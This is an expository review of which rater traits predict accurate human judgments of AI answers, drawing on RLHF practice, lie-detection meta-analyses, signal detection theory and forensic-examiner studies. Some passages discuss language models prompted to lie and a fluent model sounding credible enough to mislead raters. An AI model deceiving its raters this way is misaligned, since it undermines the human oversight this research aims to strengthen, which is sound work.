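# Which rater characteristics predict accurate judgments of AI honesty and quality

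## What raters judge and how their accuracy is measured

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater reads an answer, or compares two answers to the same question, and reports which is better, whether a claim is true or whether some part is misleading. Developers use these judgments to train the next version of a system and to check the current one, so raters' mistakes can affect how the system behaves. Raters differ in expertise, confidence, age and command of the language they are reading. If one of these characteristics predicted accuracy, developers would know whom to hire and whose judgments to trust. Most of the relevant research comes from outside AI training. Psychologists have spent decades testing how well people detect lies, and other researchers have tested forensic examiners and people trying to recognise AI-made text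 and voices.

Ratings enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest version into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmlessness. If more than one rater ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which can score any output, including those no person has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some methods train on the rankings directly, without a reward model, and in others a language model does the ranking under principles that people chose. In the standard version, a habit that raters share, such as favouring answers that sound confident, carries over into the scores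 for answers nobody rated.

All this assumes that raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but an unaided person often can't when the answer is a long proof or a large piece of software. Methods for supervising AI on such tasks are called scalable oversight. They typically give the rater help, such as a second model's critique of the answer or a debate between two models arguing opposite sides. The rater's accuracy still matters when a person gives the final verdict.

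### Quality, honesty and provenance

Suppose a chatbot tells a user how much of a medicine to take. One rater might judge the answer's quality, including whether the dose is right and the explanation is clear. Another might judge its honesty, meaning whether it matches what the chatbot in some sense believes. A third might judge only whether a person or an AI wrote the text (its provenance). Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at another, because a wrong dose can be an honest error and a person could give the right dose or the wrong one.

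Honesty is the hardest of these to define because it requires a standard for what an AI system believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) contains a workable one. The researchers asked a model each question five times under an ordinary helpful-assistant instruction, with no incentive to lie, and treated a consistent answer as the model's "default belief". They counted an answer that contradicted the default belief as a lie, for example when the model played a character who denies established facts. They also discarded every question on which the default answer was false, which guarantees that the model had the knowledge it contradicted. As a result, every lie on the remaining questions is also factually false, so a rater who only checked the facts would get a perfect score for detecting dishonesty. The same rater would misjudge a model whose default belief is mistaken.

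AI raters seem to take this shortcut. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) sorted the reasons a Mistral language model gave when it misjudged whether texts were deceptive, and concluded that such models tend to treat factual accuracy as a proxy for honesty. With personal narratives, where there is nothing to look up, the model often judged deceptive texts to be honest because their tone seemed sincere. Human raters of AI answers could take the same shortcut, and a test in which the false answers are always the dishonest ones can't show whether they did.

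Provenance has the clearest ground truth (the independently known right answer) because whoever assembled the test knows where each text came from. That makes it convenient to study, but the results may not apply to judging AI in general, since someone who can spot machine-written prose may not be able to spot a wrong drug dose in it.

### When a rating can be accurate

Some ratings have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play, often without anyone having decided which. In the extension role, they try to answer as the system's designers would. In the evidence role, their judgments count as independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they are entitled to settle the matter because they represent the public, like a small legislature.

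In Coyne's examples, raters supply evidence about facts when they judge whether a model has a medication dose right, and about community standards when they judge whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music. They extend the designers' taste when they judge whether a model should sound excited or neutral, which is for the designers to settle. Coyne thinks democratic input is needed on whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, even though there is a fact about who won.

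Raters can be accurate or inaccurate in the ordinary sense only in the evidence role. They can be wrong about a dose, or about the spread of opinion, such as how many people would take offence. A rater who personally takes no offence isn't making an error. In the extension role, a rater can fail to reproduce the designers' view, but that is a lack of fidelity, and the designers' view may itself be wrong. Someone who simply prefers shorter answers isn't mistaken about anything. Looking for accurate raters therefore makes sense for only part of what raters do, and a single question such as "which answer is better?" mixes that part with the rest. Coyne recommends splitting the judgment into separate dimensions, each with its own choice of raters, instructions and checks.

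Developers often have no independent answer to check raters against, so they measure agreement instead. According to Coyne, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project selected raters using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers. This is a reasonable test of extension, but it measures accuracy only insofar as the researchers were right. The same caution applies to any gold item (a test item with a supposedly known answer) whose answer rests only on the researchers' opinion.

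Agreement among raters is no safer as a measure of accuracy. Two raters who call every statement true agree perfectly, but if half the statements are lies, they are right only half the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this kind of agreement, but not for a mistake that raters share. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) describes a worldwide stereotype of liars as people who fidget and avoid eye contact. Raters who all relied on it would agree that a nervous but truthful person was lying. Low agreement is ambiguous too. Coyne suggests that it may come partly from instructions that leave raters unsure whose standard to apply.

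### Discrimination and response bias

Bond and DePaulo's paper is the standard summary of how well people detect lies. It pools results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 raters who judged strangers' statements in real time without special training or equipment. On average, they got 54% of judgments right, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

The gap between those last two figures shows that a percentage correct mixes two things: the ability to tell lies from truths (discrimination) and a leaning towards one verdict (response bias). Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, separates them. Imagine that each statement gives the rater an impression of dishonesty, stronger or weaker. Lies give somewhat stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds of statement overlap. The rater sets a threshold on this scale and calls everything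 above it a lie. If the impressions from truths and from lies follow normal curves of equal width, two numbers describe the rater's performance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of lies that the rater calls lies, F is the share of truths that the rater calls lies, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Discrimination, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the centres of the two curves. It is zero for someone who can't tell lies from truths at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

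Bond and DePaulo's average rater correctly judged 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so H is 0.47 and F is 0.39. The corresponding z values are −0.075 and −0.279, which give a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about 0.18. The positive c means that the rater needs a stronger impression of deceit than an unbiased rater would before calling something a lie, a tendency researchers call truth bias. An unbiased rater with the same d′ would judge about 54% of truths and 54% of lies correctly, so overall accuracy would be the same.

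A d′ of 0.20 is small. It means that a random lie would seem more suspicious than a random truth about 56% of the time. That figure is the relevant one when raters compare two answers, as they do in much of RLHF, because a general tendency to judge answers truthful can't favour either one, although a tendency to prefer whichever comes first can. Bond and DePaulo's own mean d′ is slightly higher, at 0.24 over 207 samples, partly because of rounding and partly because they computed d′ within each sample before averaging.

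Raters' tendency to call statements true (bias) varies much more between studies than their ability to tell truths from lies (discrimination). After Bond and DePaulo removed sampling error, the share of statements that raters called true had a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points across studies, compared with 4.5 for the share they judged correctly. The two shares were unrelated. Where raters caught more lies, they also tended to misjudge more truths, which Bond and DePaulo attributed largely to differences in the threshold for calling a statement a lie.

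An experiment with AI raters deliberately produced the same pattern. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models the principles of one of seven theories of deception, and in half the runs added passages from that theory's literature. The models judged 700 statements, for 39,200 judgments in all. Depending on the theory, they called between 32% and 88% of the statements true, while accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%. The theories mostly gave the models a rule for what to answer when in doubt. Guidelines for human raters may well work similarly, in which case an instruction to be sceptical would produce more flags without making each flag more trustworthy. This extrapolates from machines to people, though the differences between Bond and DePaulo's studies suggest the same.

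Both discrimination and the direction of the bias vary with the kind of judgment. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants who rated the accuracy of news. Participants rated true news above false news by 1.12 standard deviations. The comparable gap between truths and lies on rating scales in Bond and DePaulo's data is 0.34. The news raters also erred towards disbelief, judging false items more accurately than true ones. They probably discriminated better because people can compare a news claim with what they already know, which they usually can't do with a stranger's account of a private experience.

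Judging whether an AI's answer is correct looks more like the news task, so 54% would be a poor estimate of raters' accuracy at it. The figure is more relevant to honesty judgments based on tone and manner, though the conditions still differ. The typical study in Bond and DePaulo's collection gave 41 raters 16 messages of under a minute each, while someone rating an AI can usually reread. The switch to text probably matters less. Raters who read transcripts told lies from truths about as well as those who heard the speaker, although they were less inclined to believe the messages than raters who both saw and heard the speaker.

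### Base rates

In 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 samples, exactly half the statements were lies. Lies may be much rarer outside the laboratory, and the probability that a verdict is correct depends on how common they are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are lies and the average rater's H and F stay the same. The rater then correctly identifies about 24 lies but also labels about 371 true statements as lies, so only 6% of the accusations are right.

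| Share of lies | Judgments correct | "Lie" verdicts correct | "Truthful" verdicts correct | Score for calling everything true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| 20% | 58% | 23% | 82% | 80% |
| 5% | 60% | 6% | 96% | 95% |

The rater's discrimination is the same in every row. The overall score rises only because truths, which this rater judges more accurately, make up more of the set. Even so, it falls far behind the score of someone who calls everything true without reading it. Under the signal detection model, a rater with a d′ of 0.20 who wanted the most correct judgments at a 5% lie rate should set the threshold some 14 standard deviations above the midpoint, and so in effect never say "lie". That would be useless for overseeing AI, since the rare deceptive answer may be the one that matters. Percentage correct is therefore a poor measure of raters when the test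 set is unbalanced. Bond and DePaulo found it almost interchangeable with d′, but they had given accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies equal weight.

If a rater correctly judges 61% of truths and 47% of lies, their overall accuracy should rise linearly from 47% to 61% as the share of truths goes from none to all. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Serota, Park and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments that varied this share, with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly in each, with an average correlation of .61. This is what one would expect if raters keep the same threshold when the share of truths changes.

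This dependence on the mix is central to truth-default theory, which holds that people passively believe what they hear and are usually right to, because most communication is honest. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data from this standpoint, covering truth bias, the higher accuracy on truths than on lies (the "veracity effect") and the implications of the near-universal even split between truths and lies. On this view, the 54% figure reflects the design of the experiments as well as the people in them. A tendency to believe looks like a defect when half the statements are lies, but it can serve people well in ordinary conversation. It would serve a rater badly on answers chosen because they looked suspicious. In Markowitz and Levine's summary, the two best ways to detect a lie are evidence and confession, neither of which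 was available for the statements they used. A rater who can look up the right dose has evidence, at least about whether the answer is correct.

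## How much people differ in detecting lies

A trait can identify accurate raters only if some raters are more accurate than others. The 54% average from lie-detection research is consistent with nearly everyone being close to 54%, or with a gifted minority scoring 80% while the rest guess. Scores within a single experiment vary a lot, and it isn't unusual for someone to get three-quarters of the judgments right. But most of these tests are short, so people's scores would differ by luck even if everyone were equally skilled.

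Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, whose 2006 paper produced the 54% figure, addressed this problem in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008). According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, it was the first large-scale analysis of how individuals differ in detecting deception. They used 247 samples of raters to estimate the true spread, which is the standard deviation of accuracy between raters that would remain if the test were infinitely long.

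### Separating skill from luck

The observed standard deviation of raters' accuracy was 12.78 percentage points. To see how much of this luck could produce, suppose that every rater has the same 54% chance of judging any statement correctly. On a test of n statements, their percentage scores would have a standard deviation of

100 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / n)

On a typical test of 16 statements, chance alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points. Raters of identical ability would therefore look almost as varied as real raters do. Among 41 such raters, about three would get at least 12 statements right by luck.

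Luck matters less as a test gets longer, and Bond and DePaulo used this to remove it. They fitted a straight line to the samples:

s = a + b/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of accuracy in a sample and n is the number of judgments each rater made. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the intercept a is the estimate of the true spread. This estimate was 0.80 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 1.47. If raters' true accuracy follows a normal curve with that spread, 19 out of 20 raters have a true accuracy between about 52% and 56%.

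Other results in the paper are consistent with this. The best raters scored 75.70%, while chance alone would have produced best scores of 76.44%. Raters who did better on lies also did not tend to do better on truths (the correlation was −.09). Differences in skill would make this correlation positive, because a skilled rater should be above average on both, while differences in truth bias, the tendency to call statements true, would make it negative. The covariance between the two accuracies equals the variance of overall accuracy minus the variance of truth bias, so a negative value means that raters differed more in truth bias than in accuracy.

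### The most a trait could predict

These small differences put a ceiling on how well any trait can predict scores. A rater's observed score is the sum of true accuracy and luck, and luck is unrelated to the rater's traits. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true accuracy. Now imagine an ideal trait that tracks true accuracy perfectly. Its correlation with the observed scores would be

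(standard deviation of true accuracy) / (standard deviation of observed scores) = √reliability

The published reliability of lie-detection scores is .07, so the highest correlation a rater trait could be expected to have with those scores is about .26. Even a trait that perfectly tracked the underlying ability would explain only 7% of the variance in scores, and a real trait, such as years of experience, would explain less.

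The reported reliability of .07 is inconsistent with the reported true spread of 0.80 points. Dividing the square of 0.80 by the square of the observed spread, 12.78, gives a reliability of about .004. A reliability of .07 would imply a true spread of about 3.4 points, about four times the published estimate.

Most of the gap seems to come from fitting a straight line. The variances from luck and true differences add, so the observed standard deviation should follow a curve, s = √(τ² + b²/n), where τ is the true spread and b²/n is the variance from luck on a test of n judgments. If τ is 3 points, the observed standard deviation is 17.9 on a test of 8 judgments and 8.4 on a test of 40. A straight line through those two points has an intercept of 0.79, so a true spread of 3 points can look like one of 0.80. Near a typical test length, the intercept is roughly τ²/s, so dividing it by s gives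 the approximate reliability. Here 0.80/12.78 is .06, close to the published figure.

On this reading, the true spread is nearer 3 points than 1, and the confidence interval becomes roughly 1.2 to 4.3. This is an inference from the algebra; Bond and DePaulo's own estimate is 0.80. In *Methodological issues in meta-analyzing standard deviations* (2008), Pigott and Wu commented on the technique used by Bond and DePaulo, who replied in the same issue.

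A much longer test avoids most of this difficulty. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 people each answered eight short questions, such as their favourite holiday destination or their parents' occupation, and lied in about half of their answers. Everyone then judged everyone else's answers, which gave nearly 390 usable judgments per rater. The standard deviation of accuracy was 3 points, and chance alone would give about 2.5. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance leaves a true spread of about 1.6 points, although rounding in the published figure allows anything from almost zero to 2.4. One experiment with 50 people can't settle the matter, but it suggests that a true spread much above 3 points is unlikely for this kind of task.

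Studies of particular traits have found what one would expect if the ceiling is low. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, pooled 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Each trait rests on only some of those studies:

| Trait | Relationship with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Experience | r = −.08, from 13 studies |
| Education | r = .03, from 4 studies |
| Confidence | Not significant |
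| Age | Not significant |
| Gender | Not significant |

The correlations for experience and education weren't significant either. With an observed standard deviation of 12.78, a correlation of −.08 means a rater with one standard deviation more experience scores about one point lower. If the ceiling is .26, the same correlation could reflect a link of about −.3 with true accuracy. Experience may therefore still be related to ability, but it makes very little difference to scores on tests like these.

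Four studies provide little evidence about education, and there is even less evidence about personality. Levine and colleagues list extroversion, neuroticism and self-monitoring among the traits that the meta-analysis found to be unrelated to accuracy, but Aamodt and Custer reported having too few relevant studies to examine personality. Bond and DePaulo seem to cite the same article as "Aamodt and Mitchell". If so, both citations refer to the same evidence.

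### Raters and senders

Bond and DePaulo also estimated how much senders, the people who make the statements, differ. Senders vary in how easy they are to judge correctly (detectability) and in how widely they are believed, whether or not they are lying (credibility). Raters vary in ability and in truth bias, or credulity. The table gives Bond and DePaulo's estimates next to the standard deviations from the experiment with 50 raters, all in percentage points. The experiment's figures still include about 2.5 points of chance variation.

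| Difference between people | Bond and DePaulo (2008), true spread | Levine and colleagues, observed spread |
|---|---|---|
| Rater ability | 0.80 | 3 |
| Rater credulity | 5.13 | 9 |
| Sender detectability | 5.49 | 8 |
| Sender credibility | 11.58 | 8 |

The exact ratios are doubtful, particularly if the true spread of rater ability is closer to 3 points than to 0.80. But rater ability varies least in both columns. Bond and DePaulo's senders differed about seven times as much in detectability as raters did in ability, and the gap was still large in the other experiment.

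The choice of senders can therefore distort a test of raters. Levine and colleagues describe senders as "matched" if they seem honest when they are honest and dishonest when they lie, and "mismatched" if they give the opposite impression. Raters can score far below chance on a mismatched sender, so a test with only two or three senders may produce a high or low average that is a poor measure of the raters' ability. Levine and colleagues repeatedly drew simulated experiments from their data and found that results became more stable as the number of judgments grew, and that using too few senders risked findings that wouldn't replicate.

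In AI evaluation, the sender is a model. If the pattern carries over from human senders, a developer who tests raters on a single model's answers may learn mostly how easy it is to tell when that model is lying. Senders also vary widely in how credible they seem, which is a concern because developers can change how a model sounds. A model that sounds believable could mislead good and bad raters alike. This is an extrapolation from human senders, whose manner comes partly from habit and partly from nerves.

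### Why the differences are so small

People might be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs. This matters for choosing raters, because people with better beliefs about the signs should stand out in the first case, but nobody can do well if the signs are missing.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the two explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge things they can't observe directly. A rater can't observe that someone is lying but can observe cues, such as how detailed or plausible a story is. The analysis takes a set of cues and makes two statistical predictions from them. One predicts whether the sender is actually lying, and the other predicts whether raters will think so. Accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgments and the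 truth, then breaks down into

r = R_D × R_P × G

R_D is the correlation between the first prediction and actual lying, so it measures how much the cues reveal about lying. R_P is the correlation between the second prediction and raters' judgments, which is higher when raters use the cues consistently. G is the correlation between the two predictions, which is high when raters rely on the cues that predict lying. The formula assumes that the errors in the two predictions are unrelated.

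Hartwig and Bond combined 59 analyses covering 3,428 senders for R_D, and 30 analyses covering 1,178 senders and 3,497 raters for R_P. They couldn't calculate G within individual studies, so they took an accuracy of .21 from the earlier literature and used it to solve for G. For comparison, they cited Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 review of 249 lens-model studies of other judgments.

| | Judgments of lying | Other judgments |
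|---|---|---|
| How well cues predict the truth (R_D) | .36 | .80 |
| How well cues predict judgments (R_P) | .63 | .81 |
| Match between the predictions (G) | .93 | .80 |
| Accuracy (r) | .21 | .56 |

Accuracy is limited mainly by R_D, which reflects how informative the cues to lying are. If raters weighted the cues perfectly but used them no more consistently, their accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. If raters stayed the same but the cues to lying were as informative as those in other domains, accuracy would be about .47. This may be why training people to recognise the signs of lying has brought little or no improvement.

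Because G is calculated as a remainder, it includes any errors in the other three numbers. Hartwig and Bond acknowledge that the errors in the two predictions may be correlated. If they are as correlated as they usually are in other domains, G falls to between .73 and .86. Wrong beliefs could then reduce accuracy more, but weak cues would still limit it most. A single rater with average accuracy on lies and on truths would produce verdicts that correlate only about .08 with the truth, compared with the accuracy figure of .21 in the breakdown. Much of the cue research averages judgments over many raters, which cancels out some of their individual noise, so the breakdown may describe a group's shared way of judging better than any one person's.

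Hartwig and Bond's comparison of individual cues supports the same conclusion without relying on G. Across 57 cues, those more strongly related to actual lying were also more strongly related to being judged a liar (r = .59). Raters overestimated how much the cues revealed, but they did not demonstrably mistake a sign of honesty for a sign of lying, or the reverse. This tempers the worry about the stereotype of the shifty-eyed liar. When surveyed, people in 51 of 58 countries named gaze more often than any other sign of lying. Eye contact correlated only −.15 with their actual judgments, however, so people don't seem to know what they base those judgments on.

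Seeming incompetent was the cue most strongly correlated with being judged a liar. Apparent competence had a correlation of −.59 with perceived deception but only −.02 with actual deception, although the second figure comes from three studies with 90 senders. Current language models write fluently and sound knowledgeable about almost anything, so a rater who treats competence as a sign of honesty would tend to trust them whether or not they were honest.

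Weak cues also help explain why raters differ so little. R_D depends on the material, so it is the same for everyone who judges a given set of statements, while R_P and G can vary between raters. Suppose R_P × G is .5 for one rater and .7 for another. When R_D is .36, their accuracies are .18 and .25, a gap of .07. When R_D is .80, their accuracies are .40 and .56, a gap of .16. Raters who differ little in detecting lies may therefore differ more on tasks with stronger cues, such as checking a calculation.

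### The dispute over "wizards"

The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman disputed that people are so alike, arguing that a few, whom they called wizards, detect lies far better than chance. Part of their evidence came from *A Few Can Catch a Liar* (Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank, 1999), which reported high accuracy in two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists. These groups watched videotapes of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. O'Sullivan and Ekman also tested large numbers of people and followed up the high scorers to find exceptional individuals.

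In 2007 Bond and Uysal replied that chance could explain the wizards' scores. Suppose that 10,000 people, each with a true accuracy of 54%, judge ten statements. About 200 of them will get at least nine right. If these 200 take another ten-item test, about 18 will get at least eight right. Those 18 will have two impressive results but no special ability. O'Sullivan defended the wizards in the same journal that year. The two sides later disputed how each had handled the evidence. After Bond criticised two of their publications in 2008, Ekman and O'Sullivan's side responded in *Scoring and reporting* that the criticism relied on a "tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript.

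Bond and Uysal's argument shows only that luck could have produced the scores. The small true spread doesn't rule out wizards either, because very rare people hardly affect a standard deviation. If one person in 1,000 were 30 points more accurate than everyone else, and the rest were identical, the true spread would be about 0.95 points, which is inside Bond and DePaulo's confidence interval. Their results do rule out wizards common enough to make up a noticeable part of an ordinary sample of raters.

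Retesting people on new material can tell skill from luck if the second test is long enough and the researchers count only its results. Gary Bond (not Charles Bond) tried something similar in *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008). He showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons, aiming to find experts and assess them twice using four tests. He found two, both correctional officers, who were over 80% accurate in the first assessment. This is better evidence that exceptional lie detectors exist than a single high score, but two people are too few to show which traits such people share, so a developer looking for raters would have to rely on the test itself.

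O'Sullivan also argues that participants in a typical experiment have little to lose if a rater catches them lying, so they may show few signs of strain for even a skilled rater to detect. In *Police lie detection accuracy*, O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of 31 police groups in eight countries and found that officers were more accurate when the lies mattered personally to the liar or brought substantial rewards or punishments. This finding fits the lens model, in which stronger cues raise accuracy and can make differences between raters easier to see. It fits less well with Bond and DePaulo's 2006 analysis, in which, according to Levine and colleagues, accuracy stayed a little above chance whatever the stakes.

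*High stakes lies* describes an experiment in which 107 people watched 36 videos of others lying or telling the truth in an extremely high-stakes, real-life situation. The 70 police officers averaged 72% accuracy and the 37 other participants 68%, so people can do far better than the usual 54% with the right material. The 4-point difference between the groups was small compared with the 14 points or more by which both exceeded the usual average. O'Sullivan may well be right that ordinary experiments understate how well people can detect lies. But a high average doesn't show that those experiments also conceal large differences between people. For that to be true, people's true accuracy on high-stakes lies would have to vary widely.

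### Expecting lies, with nothing to check

Bond and DePaulo concede that their conclusions apply to unusual conditions, in which experimenters had warned raters to expect lies. Outside the laboratory, people first have to wonder whether someone is lying, and they may differ more in how often they suspect a lie than in how well they judge once prompted. The same could be true of people who rate AI answers. A rater asked which of two answers is more helpful is not warned that either might be deceptive, so a test that gives this warning may not identify the raters who would notice deception without it.

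Raters in these experiments also had no outside evidence. Aamodt and Custer note that real judgments of deception often depend on whether a story makes sense and whether it conflicts with what the person or others have said before. They therefore allow that the artificial tasks, as well as people's limitations, may explain why no trait predicted accuracy. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) summarises a related objection from Tim Levine's team that most experiments have raters passively watch for signs of lying, whereas a real interrogator asks strategic questions.

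A person judging an AI's answer can often ask a follow-up question, compare the reply with an earlier one or look up the claim, which these raters couldn't do. Each of these provides more information, and people probably differ in how well they use it. It is therefore reasonable to expect a true spread of 1 to 3 points among raters who can judge only by an AI's tone and manner. The spread could be several times larger among raters who can investigate, but lie-detection experiments don't provide an estimate for them.

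## Professional experience in lie detection and forensic comparison

Police officers, court judges, psychiatrists and auditors have years of practice judging whether people are lying, but in experiments they do no better than students. Forensic examiners, however, who decide whether two fingerprints, faces or handwriting samples come from the same person, are more accurate than untrained people, sometimes by a wide margin. Comparing these groups helps show when job experience is a good reason to trust a rater's judgment.

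### Professionals who judge lies

Bond and DePaulo's 2006 analysis includes 19 studies in which professionals and other people judged the same statements. Across 20 comparisons, the professionals' accuracy was 0.025 standard deviations lower (d = −.025), with a 95% confidence interval from −.105 to .055. If scores have a standard deviation of about 12.8 percentage points, as in Bond and DePaulo's 2008 analysis, the professionals were about 0.3 points less accurate. At the top of the interval, they would be only 0.7 points more accurate.

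The "professionals" included customs officers, job interviewers, polygraph examiners and even criminals, so the average could hide one skilled occupation among several unskilled ones. But Aamodt and Custer also found no advantage for police officers, detectives, court judges or psychologists. In their analysis, professional lie catchers averaged 55.5% accuracy and other people 54.2%, a difference that wasn't significant.

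Professionals may be more suspicious than other people. Across all the studies in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, professionals called 52.3% of statements true, compared with 55.7% for everyone else. The gap was smaller, and not statistically significant, when both groups judged the same statements. Bond and DePaulo point out that the professionals rarely judged their peers, while students often judged other students. The professionals' apparent scepticism could therefore partly be distrust of outsiders.

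A writer in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, objects that research on signs of lying has almost entirely studied Western students telling relatively low-stakes lies. Police officers might do better with the kind of liar they meet at work. They did in the high-stakes experiment described earlier, but the other participants did nearly as well, so any effect of experience was probably small.

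### What training adds

Training has a clearer effect than experience. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies, with 3,614 participants, that compared trained people with an untrained control group. Training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. With the same 12.8-point standard deviation, that is about 4 points, such as from 54% to 58%. Published studies showed a larger gain (0.37) than unpublished ones (0.20), so the real benefit may be somewhat smaller.

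Some of this could be a change in response bias. A course that only made people more suspicious would help them catch lies but would also make them misjudge more truths. In the 11 studies that reported the two separately, accuracy on lies rose by 0.42 standard deviations, while accuracy on truths barely changed (0.06). People therefore seem to have become better at telling lies from truths. The results also depended on what the course taught:

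| Aim of the course | Change in accuracy on lies | Change in accuracy on truths |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting lies (6 studies) | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Detecting truths (4 studies) | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Both kinds of course seem to have improved discrimination while also biasing people towards the verdict that the course emphasised. Hauch and colleagues couldn't measure this bias directly, because most studies didn't report how often people answered "lie", but they describe a 2009 experiment that isolated it. In that experiment, Masip and colleagues taught people useless signs of either lying or truthfulness, and people's verdicts shifted strongly towards whichever they had been taught to spot. A course for people who rate AI answers could create the same bias, so a developer would need to test the trained raters on honest answers as well as dishonest ones.

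The courses that worked best taught people to pay attention to what someone says, such as how detailed and logically structured a story is. They raised accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations, or about 8 points, while courses on body language and voice raised it by 0.28 standard deviations. Courses lasting 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect. However, five of the seven studies of verbal content taught signs of truthfulness, and no other kind of course did, so it is hard to tell whether the larger gain came from focusing on what people say or from looking for signs of truthfulness.

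*A test of the micro-expressions training tool* (Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues) found no advantage for people trained to notice fleeting facial expressions. The experiment split 90 people into three groups, and each person judged only five videos, so it could easily have missed a gain of 4 points.

Hauch and colleagues' results are encouraging for raters who read text, since they can still use verbal content. But many of these verbal signs may not work on AI answers, because they rest on the theory that people describe remembered events differently from invented ones. A language model has no memory of the event whether its answer is true or false, and it can add convincing detail either way. It is unclear how much the courses would help professionals, because only three of the studies tested them on police or parole officers.

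### Fingerprints, firearms and handwriting

*Identifying Fingerprint Expertise* (Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy, 2011) compared 37 practising fingerprint examiners from five Australian police organisations with 37 undergraduates. Each person saw 36 simulated crime-scene prints, each next to a complete print from a known finger. Twelve pairs matched, twelve were similar-looking prints from different people that the researchers had found by searching a national database, and twelve were random mismatches. Participants had to lean towards "same" or "different" on a 12-point scale, so they couldn't call a comparison inconclusive, as examiners often do in real cases.

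The examiners recognised 92% of the matches. They wrongly matched 3 of the 444 look-alike pairs (0.68%) and none of the random ones. The students wrongly matched 55% of the look-alikes. With matches as the signal, the examiners' average rates on matches and look-alikes give a d′ of about 3.9, compared with 0.20 for the average rater of lies. Their criterion, c, was about 0.5, so they leaned towards "different" when unsure. This bias is sensible because a false match can help convict an innocent person.

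Experience may not account for the whole gap. The students took part for course credit and had less reason to try hard, and people who are good at spotting patterns may be more likely to become examiners. Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain the difference between 0.68% and 55%.

Later tests have measured the errors of larger groups of examiners but haven't compared them with novices. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), researchers assigned 100 pairs of fingerprints to each of 156 examiners. The comparison prints came from searches of the FBI's database, which is large enough to turn up very similar prints from different people. Each examiner was assigned 20 matching pairs and 80 non-matching pairs but didn't know the proportion (To and Cuellar, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al.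 2025*, 2026). The examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2% of the matching ones. These rates are low partly because the examiners didn't have to reach a verdict. They gave none on a third of the matching pairs, either because the comparison was inconclusive or because they thought the print was unusable.

Firearms examiners, who judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases, also make few errors. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons that the researchers designed to be difficult, and wrongly reported a match in less than 1%.

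Handwriting is harder to compare because the same person writes differently from one occasion to the next. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, asked 86 practising examiners to make up to 100 comparisons each over about ten months. Examiners could conclude that the known writer had, probably had, probably had not or had not written the sample, or they could give no conclusion. When someone else had written the sample, they wrongly concluded that the known writer had definitely written it in 3.1% of comparisons. The rate rose to 8.7% when the two writers were twins.

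| Test | Examiners | Wrong "same source" verdicts | Wrong "different source" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, verdict required (look-alikes only for wrong matches) | 37 | 0.68% | 7.88% |
| Fingerprints, verdict optional | 156 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Bullets | 173 | 0.66% | 2.87% |
| Cartridge cases | 173 | 0.93% | 1.87% |
| Handwriting, definite verdicts only | 86 | 3.1% | 1.1% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tests differed in difficulty and in the answers they allowed. A dispute over the handwriting study shows how much this matters. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that researchers should leave inconclusive answers out of the total, which raises the 3.1% error rate to 3.6%. Kukucka also objected to counting only definite mistakes as errors. If wrong answers of "probably written" counted too, the rate would be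 about 9%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, responded that examiners say "probably" to convey that the evidence is weaker, and that their own rates of correct answers don't count inconclusive answers as correct either. Both ways of counting are defensible for different purposes. Anyone who lets AI raters answer "unsure" will face the same choice when scoring them.

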